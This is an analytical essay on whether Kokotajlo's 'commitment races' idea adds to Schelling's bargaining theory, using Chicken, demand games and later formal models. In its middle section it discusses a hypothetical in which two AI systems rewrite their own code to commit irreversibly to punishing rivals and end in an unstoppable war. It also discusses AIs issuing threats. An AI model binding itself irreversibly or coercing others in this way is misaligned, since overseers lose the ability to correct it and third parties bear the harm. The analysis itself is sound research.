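# What the idea of commitment races adds to Schelling's theory of commitment

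## What is a commitment race, and what does the charge of rediscovery say?

In a commitment race, each of several agents gains by binding itself to a course of action before the others do, so all of them bind themselves sooner than is good for them jointly. The agents may be people, firms, states or computer programs. The term comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, who described the problem on an online forum in 2019. The study of commitment as a bargaining tactic is much older. Its best-known text is *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the American economist Thomas Schelling. How much the newer idea adds to that book is an open question.

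### The game of Chicken

The simplest place to see the problem is a game called Chicken. Two drivers head for each other on a narrow road, and each either swerves or drives straight on. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves wins a little prestige, and the one who swerved loses a little. If both swerve, nothing changes. If neither does, they crash. Suppose a crash costs ten times as much as losing face. The payoffs are then as follows, with driver A's number first:

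| | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A drives straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If B is going to swerve, A does best to go straight (1 beats 0). If B is going straight, A does best to swerve (−1 beats −10). A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Roger Myerson (2009) explains that this matters because the players could not all believe a prediction that wasn't a Nash equilibrium, as at least one of them would then want to do something else.

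Chicken has three such equilibria. In the first, A goes straight and B swerves. In the second, B goes straight and A swerves. In the third, each driver goes straight with probability 1/10. Swerving and going straight then both yield −0.1 on average, so neither driver has a reason to change. The third equilibrium is the only one in which both drivers use the same strategy, but they crash one time in a hundred, and both would do better if they could count on each other to swerve.

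The payoffs alone do not settle which of the three equilibria will come about. On Myerson's account, Schelling argued that anything in a game's setting or history that draws the players' attention to one equilibrium may lead them to expect it, and so to play it. Commitment instead changes the game. Suppose A pulls out the steering wheel and throws it onto the road where B can see it. A can no longer swerve, so the upper row of the table disappears. B now has to choose between −1 and −10, and swerves. A has won by having fewer options. *Commitment* here means a step by which an agent removes or penalises its own later options so that others expect it to act in a certain way.

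If A had kept the steering wheel and only announced, "I will go straight whatever you do," B would have had reason to doubt it, since A would still prefer to swerve if B stayed on course. A threat, promise or commitment is *credible* when others have good reason to believe that the agent will carry it out. Game theorists build this test into a stricter kind of equilibrium, the *subgame perfect equilibrium*, which rules out empty threats by requiring the players' plans to be best responses from every point in the game onward, including points that nobody expects to reach.

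B also has to see the commitment in time. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy the world if anyone attacks, and plans to announce it a few days later, but the attack comes before the announcement.

B has a steering wheel too, and if B throws it out first, B wins. If both drivers throw out their wheels without seeing each other do it, they crash, because neither can steer away even if they change their minds.

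### A commitment race is not a commitment problem

The term *commitment problem* sounds like "commitment race" but means nearly the opposite. Economists and political scientists use it for the inability to make a credible threat or promise. Political scientists use it to explain wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would have. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing holds it to the promise, so a declining neighbour may prefer to fight now. If the rising state had a way to bind itself, the two might avoid war.

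In a commitment race, such devices cause the trouble. The drivers crash because both can bind themselves. Myerson quotes a remark by the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten that covers both cases. They credited Schelling with first pointing out the strategic importance of "an ability or inability to make firm commitments". So an older work with "commitment" in its title may be about the inability to commit and have no bearing on races.

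### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo (2019) published *The "Commitment Races" problem* on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. He called his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held", but by September 2020 he had added a note ranking the problem among the most important things to think about.

The argument concerns agents that Kokotajlo calls consequentialists, which choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their present options came about. If someone has maliciously arranged matters so that giving in now has the best expected consequences, such an agent gives in. Moral philosophers use the word more broadly, for anyone who judges acts by their outcomes, and such a person may count a broken promise or an unfair division as a bad outcome in itself. Kokotajlo admits that his definition is fuzzy at the edges.

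He draws two traits from it. Such agents are "bullies", who threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating. They are also "cowards", who adapt to whatever incentives others have set up. In Chicken, the driver who sees the wheel on the road and swerves, without asking whether the trick was fair, is the coward, and the driver who threw it there, expecting this, is the bully. Both rely on the same calculation, since the coward plays a best response to an existing commitment and the bully chooses a commitment expecting the other side to play a best response. An agent with both traits is very nearly the player that subgame perfect equilibrium describes in textbook game theory, so at least these two terms are new names for an existing idea.

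Real people often don't behave this way. Kokotajlo describes a board game in which a friend threatened to make him lose if he made a certain move. Kokotajlo did not comply, and he guesses that most people would have thought the threat unsporting and giving in to it cowardly. He also grants that reputation keeps even consequentialists in check most of the time. They won't give a schoolyard bully their lunch money if that will bring the bully back tomorrow. He worries about cases where the stakes are too high, or the effects on reputation too weak, to restrain them.

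He adds that the folk theorem shows that the first to commit can control the other even when the two meet repeatedly. The theorem gives little support for this claim. It shows that patient players in repeated games can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, including lopsided ones, but it does not determine which outcome occurs or show that whoever commits first gets the outcome it wants.

The most concrete case in *The Commitment Races problem* involves two AI systems. Each thinks about game theory, foresees that others may try to bully it, and rewrites its own code so that it will resist and heavily punish anyone who does. But they define bullying differently. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other counts any demand for more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and end up in an all-out war that neither can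 call off.

Both solutions are rules for picking a fair agreement. The Nash bargaining solution (distinct from Nash equilibrium) is the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without an agreement. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the best agreement that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

Kokotajlo gives no figures, but a small example shows how the two rules can lead to different shares. Suppose the AIs have ten units of a resource to divide, and the second AI can use at most six. The product of their gains is largest at five units each, so that is the Nash solution. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule divides the resource in the ratio of their maximum gains, ten to six, which gives the first AI 6.25 units and the second 3.75. If the first AI insists on its Kalai-Smorodinsky share and the second on its Nash share, they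 demand 11.25 units in total, and the war follows. If they swap rules, they demand only 8.75 units, and both demands can be met. Disaster therefore requires each AI to hold the notion of fairness that favours itself, as well as the two notions being different. This is plausible for agents that choose their commitments by what they stand to gain, but it is an extra assumption.

Neither AI in this story set out to exploit anyone. Both commitments were defensive.

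### Six claims

The post runs together several claims that could be true or false separately:

1. **Whoever binds itself first gains.** The first driver to throw out the wheel wins, and the first party to commit itself to a share of a pie can get much more than the other.
2. **So all hurry.** Each agent wants its commitment in place before anyone else's, even where all would be better off if everybody waited.
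3. **Commitments made in ignorance of each other can be disastrous.** Two agents may bind themselves to incompatible courses before either learns what the other has done.
4. **AI systems could commit more firmly and more credibly than people.** A program could bind itself by altering its own code, while few people can summon a lifelong resolve on a whim. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. It was lucky for everyone that she couldn't make it stick.
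5. **The order that matters is the order of learning about each other, not clock time.** At each point in its own reasoning, Kokotajlo writes, a consequentialist is "cravenly submissive" to the commitments it has learned about by then. To be first is to commit before learning what the other will do, while the other does learn of one's own commitment. (Later writers speak of *logical time*.)
6. **The hurry makes agents commit before they have thought enough.** More thought would lead to wiser commitments, but an agent that goes on thinking may find out about someone else's commitment and feel bound to adapt to it.

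Claims 1 to 3 are about commitment in general and would hold for trade unions as well as machines. Claim 4 is a factual claim about AI. It does not produce a race by itself, but if true, it would remove something that slows races among people, whose commitments are not fully binding. Kokotajlo has other reasons to expect more threats from AI systems than from people: some systems may be hard to retaliate against, and some may care little about their reputation. These reasons concern how much an AI would gain from making threats, not how firmly it could bind itself.

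Claims 3 and 6 are easy to confuse because the AIs in the bargaining story illustrate both. But even two flawless reasoners would crash if each threw out the wheel without looking at the other, and the cause would be their failure to look rather than haste. Haste matters only for agents that need time to think and that learn about each other as they think. *The Commitment Races problem* compares their situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to let a pot of money grow or to end the game by taking the larger part of it. Both do well if the game runs long, but each would rather end it one step before the other does, and by that logic it ends immediately.

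The obvious objection is that a clever agent would see the danger and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the agent does have a motive to learn and think more, but that its wish to influence others early will still make it commit too soon. His argument doesn't show how much too soon. That depends on how much the agent would gain from further thought and lose by waiting, and he models neither.

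### The charge of rediscovery

Kokotajlo wrote that people had been thinking about the problem since at least 2016, later corrected the year to 2009, and credited Scott Garrabrant, Wei Dai and Abram Demski, who write on decision theory and AI, with having already described an important version of it. He did not mention Schelling, and a reader soon remarked that chapter 2 of *The Strategy of Conflict* contains many of the same core ideas. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’*, a forum post for much the same readership, lists the value of being able to commit oneself among the book's ideas that were already widely known there. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn had already used the steering wheel example by 1965.

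Calling this a rediscovery could mean that Kokotajlo's idea is the older one under a new name, which I will call *renaming*. Each of the six claims would then have an older counterpart that rests on the same assumptions, and someone who knew the earlier work would learn only a new term from the post.

The charge could also be the milder one that Kokotajlo applied Schelling's logic to a new case. His contribution would then be to notice that machines able to rewrite themselves fit that logic better than people do. The value of that contribution depends on whether AI systems really are such machines.

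The idea could also be mostly old but have a new part, an *extension*. That would require at least one of the six claims to contain something that the older theory neither states nor implies.

The six claims can be judged separately. The claim that binding oneself first is an advantage looks like a renaming of Schelling's idea, and the claim about AI is almost by definition an application of it. If any claims extend his theory, they are most likely claims 5 and 6, because in a standard game the order of moves is fixed in advance and players can reason for as long as they like without penalty.

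A new result would have to be a theorem, a prediction or a method that the older work lacked. A theorem might state exactly when agents that race to commit end in an *impasse*, the outcome in which both sides hold to incompatible demands. A prediction would concern behaviour, of people or AI systems, that the older theory gives no reason to expect. A method might let two agents with rigid demands avoid suffering the full loss when those demands clash. A good example or a name would not count as a result. A name can draw people to a subject, but whether this one did is a separate, historical question. The 2019 post neither contains nor claims a new result. It describes a worry and calls for a better understanding of it.

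The same standard applies to Schelling. As Myerson points out, he taught through carefully chosen examples and did not formulate general mathematical theories. Harsanyi, Selten and others built much of the formal theory afterwards, partly in response to him. Their theorems still count as new even though Schelling had already put the idea in prose, and a theorem about commitment races could be new in the same way. But this also makes the comparison harder for Kokotajlo, because the older work includes everything game theorists proved about commitment in the nearly sixty years between Schelling's book and the post.

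## Which parts of the idea did Schelling already have?

The chapter that Kokotajlo's reader had in mind was first published as a journal article. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) asked how two sides divide what is at stake, for example what price a business fetches from its one interested buyer, or which of two dynamite trucks backs up when they meet on a road wide enough for one. He left aside how the two sides look for a deal that suits both. Schelling (1960) reprinted the essay as chapter 2 of *The Strategy of Conflict* and added a chapter on "strategic moves", which puts some of the same tactics into game tables.

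### Why it pays to bind oneself

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the owner would sell it for as little as $16,000. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, so a buyer or seller who insists on one price can still accept another, and the other side knows this. The buyer can say that he won't go above $16,000, but he would pay more rather than lose the house.

Schelling describes a house buyer who wants the owner to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. The buyer makes this true by making an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. The house is worth $20,000 to him, so before the bet he would have gained $1,000 by buying it for $19,000. After the bet, buying at that price would cost him $24,000 in all, so he would walk away. The owner can see that, so he sells for $16,000, and the buyer never pays the forfeit.

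Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." Wealth, skill and intelligence don't necessarily help, and weakness sometimes does. A man at the door who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A government too weak to collect its taxes may receive aid that a stronger one would not.

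But the owner can get around the bet by offering the third party a small sum to release the buyer. If the third party refuses, the owner will sell at $16,000 and the third party will get nothing. The third party therefore does better to accept, and then the haggling starts again. This kind of penalty works only if the other side can't easily reach the person who would collect it. If an AI system committed itself by rewriting its own code, there would be no such person to buy off.

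### Means of commitment

Few people bet on the price of a house, but negotiators really use most of Schelling's other devices. The most familiar is the public pledge. Suppose a union wants a wage of $2 and expects management to offer $1.60. Before the talks, its officials tell the members that the firm could afford $2, and even that negotiators who get much less must be incompetent. The officials would then lose their posts if they gave way, so management faces a strike that the union itself can no longer prevent. National governments do something similar when their public statements stir up opinion against any concession.

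Another method is to send a delegate with fixed instructions. A buyer's agent may have authority to spend at most $16,000, while the board that could raise the limit won't meet for months. An American administration bound by a law of Congress has a firmer bargaining position than one free to strike the best bargain it can, so long as Congress will not reconvene in time to change the law. The delegate may also have its own reasons to be stubborn. An insurance company threatens a lawsuit more convincingly than a private motorist does, because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents. In the book, Schelling adds that some people have thugs and sadists guard prisoners for the same reason, and that a rational player may benefit from picking irrational agents.

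Reputation can also commit a negotiator, as a bet can. A union that deals with many employers can say that a concession to one would weaken its position with the others, but an employer with one plant and one union can't make that argument. The pledge works only if the others can see both the opening demand and the final settlement. A principle behind the demand also helps. A wage of $2.07½ is hard to defend as a final position, because $2.02¼ would do almost as well. But if a rule such as profit sharing produces $2.07½, the negotiator can defend the figure by pointing to the rule.

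None of these commitments is fully binding. For example, an opponent may argue that "productivity" has several meanings and that a lower figure would honour the pledge just as well. Often neither side knows exactly how strong the commitment is. Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way of binding themselves.

### Commitments, threats and promises

Schelling uses "commitment" narrowly, for a step that fixes what one will do. A threat fixes how one will *react* to what the other does, and the threatener must prefer not to carry it out when the time comes. If he would want to do it anyway, he is only giving a warning. For example, a landowner is giving a warning if he tells a trespasser that he will call the police, but making a threat if he says he will shoot.

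Schelling prefers to define a promise as a commitment that the other party can enforce or release as it chooses. He points out in the essay that corporations have a legal right to be sued. Nobody wants to be sued, but without that right a firm could not make a binding promise, and few would lend to it. A kidnapper may want to let his victim go, but the victim can't make a believable promise of silence. Schelling suggests that the victim might confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, so that each could expose the other.

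An unconditional commitment is equivalent to moving first. A threat leaves the first move to the other party, but it has to be in place before that party acts. Schelling writes that the other party's best defence is therefore to act before the threat can be made. If he can't do everything in time, he can hasten a first stage that commits him to the rest. For example, an army may begin an invasion with an advance force "too small and premature" to win, because the government would lose too much face by withdrawing it. The main force can then prepare without fear of a threat meant to stop it.

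### The advantage of not getting the message

A commitment works only if the other side learns of it in time, so a party who cannot learn of the other's commitment may have an advantage. Schelling illustrates this with two people who bargain by letter. Each can bind himself by signing an offer, but the other learns of it only when the letter arrives. If both know that one of them cannot receive mail, the other cannot deter him from signing by sending a signed offer. The one who can receive mail has to assume that the other may sign, and that he can prevent a deadlock only by not signing himself.

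In another of the book's cases, a husband and wife are arguing on the telephone about where to meet for dinner, and she wins by saying where she is going and hanging up. Troops from another region may control a riot better than the local police, partly because the crowd finds it harder to threaten them. Schelling concludes from such cases that full information, good communications and even rationality can be handicaps. A person who expects extortion might sensibly drug himself or break the hand he signs cheques with. But he has to make himself unreachable before the other side commits itself to a threat. After that, being out of town doesn't help, because the other side will carry out the threat anyway.

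These passages come close to claim 5, that the order of learning matters rather than clock time. In Schelling's example, the date on a letter does not determine who wins. If A signs on Monday and B signs on Tuesday without having heard from A, B is as firmly committed as A. A wins only if B hears of A's offer while B can still give way.

In Schelling's cases, however, news of a commitment travels by letter, by sight or by hearsay. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo describes agents that can also learn of a commitment by thinking about each other. Cutting the telephone line does not prevent this, since a person with no telephone can still work out what the caller would have said. Schelling does ask each letter-writer to estimate how likely it is that the other has signed or soon will. But this estimate is only a guess, and he never treats reaching a conclusion by thinking as equivalent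 to receiving the letter.

### What happens when both commit

Schelling first imagines a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If someone buying a house says "$16,000, cross my heart", he gets it for $16,000, unless the owner has already shouted "$19,000, cross my heart". When each knows the other's price limit, "the object is to be first with a firm offer". Both therefore have a reason to hurry, but hurrying does no damage, because the house is sold either way and only the price depends on who spoke first.

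If the buyer and seller bargain by letter, each may sign a commitment before the other's offer arrives. There is then no sale, because "both are bound to incompatible positions". Near the end of the essay, Schelling describes a small game in which the two sides "lock themselves in stalemate" if both commit by mistake. He adds that both would then benefit from undoing the commitments but may not agree on how, because each way of undoing them leads to a different settlement. In chapter 8 of the book, he applies the point to war, which can break out because two governments have taken irreconcilable positions and each has misjudged how firmly the other holds its own.

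Schelling wrote that recognising this danger "becomes itself a deterrent to the taking of commitments". He did not conclude that it makes people commit sooner. To see why it could deter them, suppose each driver in a game of Chicken has to decide whether to throw out the steering wheel without seeing what the other has done, and that both will swerve if neither does it. With the payoffs given earlier, throwing it out is the better choice only if the chance that the other has already done so is below one in ten.

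A commitment race needs one more step. A side that fears the other may already have committed can reduce that risk by acting earlier, before the other is likely to have done so. Fear of a crash can then lead to earlier commitments instead of preventing them. Schelling had everything he needed to make this argument, but in the essay he discusses whether to commit and says very little about how early to do it.

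Schelling says in the book that, although the first to commit wins, "the game is not like a foot race that goes to the fastest". He means that committing first, unlike crossing a finish line first, wins only if the other player responds by giving way, not that speed doesn't matter. He mentions ties in a parenthesis, as a special case.

He also saw that two parties might both be better off without the means to commit. He writes in the essay that if both fear a stalemate, they may agree to negotiate in secret so that neither can stake its reputation in public. In a footnote, he imagines two drivers disputing the right of way, which goes to the first to become fully and visibly insured. The drivers compete to be insured first, but they don't crash, because no company will insure the second driver once the first has a policy.

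The nearest thing to a race in Schelling's book concerns attacks. Chapter 9 opens with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. In the chapter's first model, peace is worth 1 to each side and a mutual attack 0, while a surprise attack gives the attacker 0.5 and the victim −0.5. Each side also has some known probability of attacking when it shouldn't, through error or irrationality. If that probability is 0.2 on both sides, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.40, so both hold back. If it is 0.8, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.10, so both attack. With these payoffs, both sides switch to attacking once the probability passes one half. Fear in this model therefore either makes no difference or makes war certain, rather than adding to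 the risk gradually.

In Schelling's race to strike first, agents hurry into an outcome that both dislike, but the reasoning doesn't carry over to commitment. A side has more reason to attack the more it expects to be attacked, whereas a driver in Chicken has more reason to keep his steering wheel the more he expects the other to have thrown his out. An attack also does the harm directly, while a commitment is meant to make the other side give way. So Schelling described a first-mover advantage in commitment, with a risk of breakdown if both sides commit, and a separate race to strike first, but he did not describe a commitment race in full.

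### The six claims against the text

In the table, "stated" means that Schelling makes the claim outright, and "implied" means that the claim follows from what he says with little added. Claim 5 has two rows because the text supports only one part of it.

| Claim | Nearest passage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Whoever binds itself first gains | Schelling's essay, p. 302: "Whoever can first commit himself wins." | Stated |
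| 2. So all hurry, to their joint loss | Essay, p. 285, on the aim of being first, and p. 299, on hastening a first stage; joint loss from haste appears only for surprise attack, in chapter 9 of the book | Implied |
| 3. Commitments made in ignorance of each other can be disastrous | Essay, p. 285, on the crossing letters; Schelling's book, pp. 201–202, on war | Stated |
| 4. AI systems could commit more firmly than people | None on AI; essay, pp. 285–286, on a society where absolute commitments are available | Absent |
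| 5a. The order of learning matters, not clock time | Essay, p. 285, on the party that messages can't reach; book, p. 161, on ignorance as an advantage | Stated |
| 5b. Agents can learn of commitments by reasoning about each other | None | Absent |
| 6. Haste makes agents commit before they have thought enough | None; the essay mentions only mistaken commitments | Absent |

The verdict on claim 4 is unsurprising for a text from 1956, but Schelling did work out much of what would follow if the claim were true. He supposes that only part of the population belongs to the cult of "cross my heart". If everybody knows who belongs, the members have the advantage, because they can make final offers while everyone else can only haggle. If AI systems could bind themselves and people could not, people would be in the position of the non-members.

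In an example from Schelling's chapter on strategic moves, two players would each like to make a threat, but each can make it believable only by arranging a penalty for itself if it doesn't follow through. One player needs a penalty of at least 3, and the other needs at least 4. If the only penalty available is below 3, neither can threaten. If it is between 3 and 4, only one can, and that player wins whatever the timing. If it is above 4, both can, and whoever threatens first wins. Stronger means of commitment can therefore turn a contest with a settled winner into one that depends on speed. Schelling doesn't make this point in general terms, but the example is the best support for claim 4 in his work.

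Claim 6 has the weakest precedent in Schelling's work. He knew that people commit themselves by mistake, for instance to a demand that the other side can't meet. But these are mistakes about the other side's limits, and none of his examples involves a mistake made for lack of time to think. His theory assumes players who calculate their advantages consciously and consistently, and it doesn't account for the time this takes. He supplies one premise of claim 6, that finding out what the other side has done can take resources. The other premise, that an agent may find this out just by continuing to think, is the part of claim 5 missing from his work.

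### What Schelling left informal

Schelling partly formalizes his theory in the chapter on strategic moves. He defines making a commitment as visibly and irreversibly lowering some of one's own payoffs. In one of his examples, the first player, Row, would get 2 without a commitment, and the second player, Column, would get 5. Row then subtracts 5 from each of its payoffs from one of its two options. Column sees that Row will now choose the other option and changes its own choice in response, so Row gets 5 and Column gets 2.

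Schelling then redraws the game to include commitment as a move, which expands the table from two rows and two columns to twelve rows and eight columns. Only Row can commit in advance in this larger game. Schelling also sketches a version in which Column may commit before Row does. Because the rules fix the order of commitment in both versions, neither can show players hurrying to commit first.

Schelling warned that a table of this kind hides the timing of moves and the means of communication, which he wanted to study. Myerson treats this problem as important in the history of game theory. Since John von Neumann, a founder of the field, theorists had reduced games that unfold over time to a single simultaneous choice of complete plans. Schelling's examples showed how much this left out. Over the next two decades, theorists worked out new kinds of equilibrium for games in which players know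 different things, communicate before acting, or move in sequence. As evidence of Schelling's influence, Myerson cites a 1961 footnote in which Harsanyi responded to Schelling's criticism by promising to extend his own theory, and a 1964 remark by Selten that the usual approach had assumed away problems of commitment.

Schelling was less satisfied. In his preface to the book's 1980 edition, he wrote that he had hoped to turn game theory towards practical applications, but that most game theorists had stayed at the mathematical frontier. His account is compatible with Myerson's, because Myerson describes new theory and Schelling had wanted more use of it.

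Schelling described only in prose how a reputation can bind someone, and Myerson models it with a two-round game. In the first round, each player gets 30 if both are friendly, but a player who turns aggressive against a friendly one gets 50. In the second, each gets 50 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive, and neither gains by deviating alone from whichever outcome they expect. The players can threaten to be aggressive in the second round if anyone was aggressive in the first. Turning aggressive in the first round would then gain a player 20 but lose them 30 in the second, leaving them worse off. The threat is credible because the second round has two equilibria, a good one and a bad one. If it had only one, the players would end up there whatever had happened before, and there would be no reputation to lose. Such a commitment is only as strong as the future benefits at stake,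 and it depends on what others expect.

Myerson also describes a case very like Kokotajlo's two AI systems with different definitions of bullying. A nation may need to react strongly to even a tiny violation of its border, or others will expect it to give up more. But if two neighbours disagree about where the border runs, what one regards as defence will look like aggression to the other, which may hit back harder. As with the AIs, both commitments are defensive. Myerson drew this lesson from Schelling and published it in 2009, ten years before *The Commitment Races problem*.

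His remedy is for the two sides to agree on the exact line in advance. He argues more generally that a threat deters only if the adversary understands its terms in detail, and that vague terms tempt the threatener to deny that they apply. Each side therefore has a reason to settle the terms with its opponent before binding itself, whereas Kokotajlo's AIs fix their terms many years before they meet. Myerson does not formally model the border case. Game theorists have studied such clashes mainly through demand games, in which each side names the share it insists on.

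## What do demand games say about simultaneous commitments?

The mathematician John Nash published the simplest demand game in 1953. Two players divide a pie of 100, and each names a share without knowing the other's. Each player gets the share it named if the two add up to 100 or less; otherwise both get nothing. Neither can revise its demand afterwards, so naming a share is a complete commitment. The economist Tymon Tatur notes in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* that the game is often used as the purest model of two sides that can both bind themselves.

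### Every split is an equilibrium

If B demands 30 out of 100, A does best to demand 70. A smaller demand would leave part of the pie unclaimed, and a larger one would leave A with nothing. Likewise, if A demands 70, B does best to demand 30. The same reasoning applies to any two demands that add up to exactly 100, such as 50 and 50 or 99 and 1, so every such pair is a Nash equilibrium. So is the pair in which both demand the whole pie, since neither can get anything by changing its own demand alone. Rohan Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, reports that even when the players can try again after each failure, any efficient division can still come about in equilibrium, and so can an endless impasse.

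Apart from the cases of total greed, players in such an equilibrium never clash, because each correctly expects the other's demand. Kokotajlo's two AIs do clash, and their war is not an equilibrium of the demand game. If the one that insisted on 6.25 of the ten units had known that the other would demand 5, it would have asked for 5 and got them. At least one of them must therefore have been wrong about the other. Agents that fix their demands years before they meet could easily be wrong in this way, but Nash's game doesn't explain why they would be.

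Nash chose among the equilibria by blurring the edge of the pie. Suppose the players are slightly unsure how much there is to divide. The chance that their demands are compatible then falls gradually as the total rises, instead of dropping from one to zero just past 100. Write P for this chance. A player who demands x gets x × P on average. Asking for one more unit gains it about P and loses it x times the fall in P. At the best demand the gain and the loss are equal, so

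x = P ÷ (the fall in P for each extra unit demanded).

The right-hand side depends only on the sum of the demands, which is the same for both players. Both must therefore demand the same amount.

Suppose the demands are 70 and 30, P is close to one, and each extra unit demanded lowers P by two percentage points. The player demanding 70 would lose an average of 1.4 units to gain one, so it does better to ask for less. The player demanding 30 would lose only 0.6, so it asks for more. Rasmusen bases his own bargaining model on the intuition that the side with the bigger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough.

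If two players' demands sum to s and they reach agreement with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(s−100)), each asks for about 48.1 and the talks fail about 2% of the time. If P falls over a range one-tenth as wide, each asks for about 49.7 and failure is ten times rarer. As the range shrinks to zero, the players approach an even split with no impasse. When they value shares differently, the same argument leads to the Nash bargaining solution. These results require P to fall smoothly. If it fell in a straight line from one at a total of 99 to zero at 101, each extra unit demanded would lower P by 50 percentage points, and any division of 99 that gave both players at least 2 would be an equilibrium.

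### Two players who may commit or wait

Players in Nash's game must commit, whereas players in a commitment race choose whether to. Suppose two players split the 100 equally if both wait. A player who commits alone gets D, which is more than 50, and leaves the other 100 − D. If both commit, each gets −k. This is Chicken with different payoffs, and in its mixed equilibrium each player commits with probability p.

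Both choices must then be equally good. Committing yields D when the other waits and −k when it doesn't, and waiting yields 50 or 100 − D. Setting the averages equal gives

(1 − p)D − pk = (1 − p)50 + p(100 − D), and so p = (D − 50)/(50 + k).

An impasse needs both to commit, which happens with probability p².

| D | k | p | Chance of impasse | Average payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0.2 | 4% | 48 |
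| 90 | 0 | 0.8 | 64% | 18 |
| 90 | 50 | 0.4 | 16% | 34 |
| 90 | 350 | 0.1 | 1% | 46 |

A larger extra gain from committing alone makes an impasse much more likely. Raising D from 60 to 90 quadruples that gain and multiplies the chance of an impasse by sixteen. A larger k, meaning a worse disaster, makes an impasse less likely, and the players commit so much less often that both are better off on average. Their average payoff is 50 − (D − 50)²/(50 + k), which rises towards 50 as k grows. This bears out Schelling's remark that the danger of stalemate deters people from committing. The result holds only if both players know k and weigh it before they commit, and if the harm falls on them and not on bystanders.

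Neither player has a positive reason to randomise with exactly these odds, but the third equilibrium fairly describes two players who are alike and cannot tell which of them should give way. If they had a way to tell, such as a custom that the elder goes first, they would use it and never crash.

### Commitments that may not hold

Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) was the first paper to turn Schelling's account of commitment into a formal bargaining game. Both players decide at the same time whether to attempt a commitment and, if so, what share to demand. Each then learns its own penalty for backing down, but not the other's. If the demands are incompatible, each player either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer and incurs the penalty. If both back down, they get a compromise that the model fixes in advance.

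A dispute in India over an anti-corruption bill shows why players may not know in advance how hard it will be to back down. When the activist Anna Hazare and the government made incompatible public demands, nobody knew which way opinion would swing. Hazare then drew so much support that he could hardly retreat, and the government backed down. The example comes from Dutta's earlier paper, *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), which also reproduces Crawford's main result in a simpler setting. In that setting, if both players back down, they split the difference between their demands.

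Crawford first let the penalty for backing down take any value within a range, but the game was too hard to analyze. He then allowed only two values, zero and an amount so high that backing down is never worthwhile. Suppose that q, the chance of the high value, is one in five, and that both players plan to demand 50 but A asks for 60 instead.

- In 4% of cases neither can back down, and A loses the 50 it would have had.
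- In 16% only B can back down, and A gets 60.
- In another 16% only A can back down, and it gets 50 as before.
- In the remaining 64% both can, and A gets 55.

A's average rises from 50 to 52.8, so the even split does not hold. When B is free to back down, it does so because it cannot tell whether A is also free, and giving way brings B 44 on average, compared with 40 for sticking to its demand.

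The temptation exists whenever q is below one half, and every equilibrium then carries some risk of impasse. For any q, there is an equilibrium in which both players demand 50(1 + q); Dutta (2011) gives the full proof in an earlier draft. With probability q², neither can back down and both get nothing. With q = 0.2, both demand 60 and reach an impasse 4% of the time. With q = 0.8, both demand 90 and reach an impasse 64% of the time. These figures match the first two rows of the table because a free player in this model weighs sticking to a demand against giving way just as a player with k = 0 weighs committing against waiting. In the table, the odds adjust to a given prize, whereas here the demands adjust to given odds.

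When q is above one half, a raised demand is too likely to end in disaster, and peaceful equilibria typically exist as well. But the bad equilibria remain, and with q = 0.95 each player may still demand 97.5, in which case both lose everything nine times in ten. A better means of commitment therefore makes agreement possible but not certain, and the players' expectations of each other matter more.

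Tatur studies the other extreme, where commitments almost never hold, and asks why anyone would still announce them. In May 2015, for example, the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, declared that his government would not give way on pensions or labour law, but in July he signed terms that broke almost all of his "red lines". In Tatur's model, each commitment holds with a very small probability, and if neither holds, the two players settle somewhere between their opening positions. A tough opening shifts this compromise in a player's favour, so both players attempt to commit in every equilibrium. They nearly always reach a deal, and as commitments become less likely to hold, the terms approach the Nash bargaining solution.

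### When both demand everything

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen (2007) found a harsher result for commitments that cannot fail but cost a little to make. In each of the two equilibria without randomising, one side takes the whole surplus. In the only symmetric equilibrium, impasse is very likely. If D is 100, k is zero and committing costs 1 in the worked example, each player commits with probability 0.98, and they reach an impasse 96% of the time.

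In 2008 the same two economists published a version in which attempts at commitment can fail. Each player may attempt a commitment, which slightly lowers its payoff. If the demands are incompatible, each player who made an attempt is independently held to its demand with probability q and otherwise has to back down. If both back down, they get a fixed compromise. In this version both players demand everything, and they reach an impasse with probability q².

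To see why, suppose the two sides would split 100 equally if neither were committed, and A has attempted to commit itself to demanding all of it. If B makes no attempt, it gets 50 when A's attempt fails and nothing when it succeeds. Making the same attempt changes B's payoff only when A's attempt fails and B's succeeds, and B then gets 100 instead of 50. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, B's attempt is worth 50 × q(1 − q) on average. With q = 0.9 that is 4.5, and B will make the attempt if it costs less. With q = 1 it is worth nothing, so a side that faces a commitment sure to succeed may give in.

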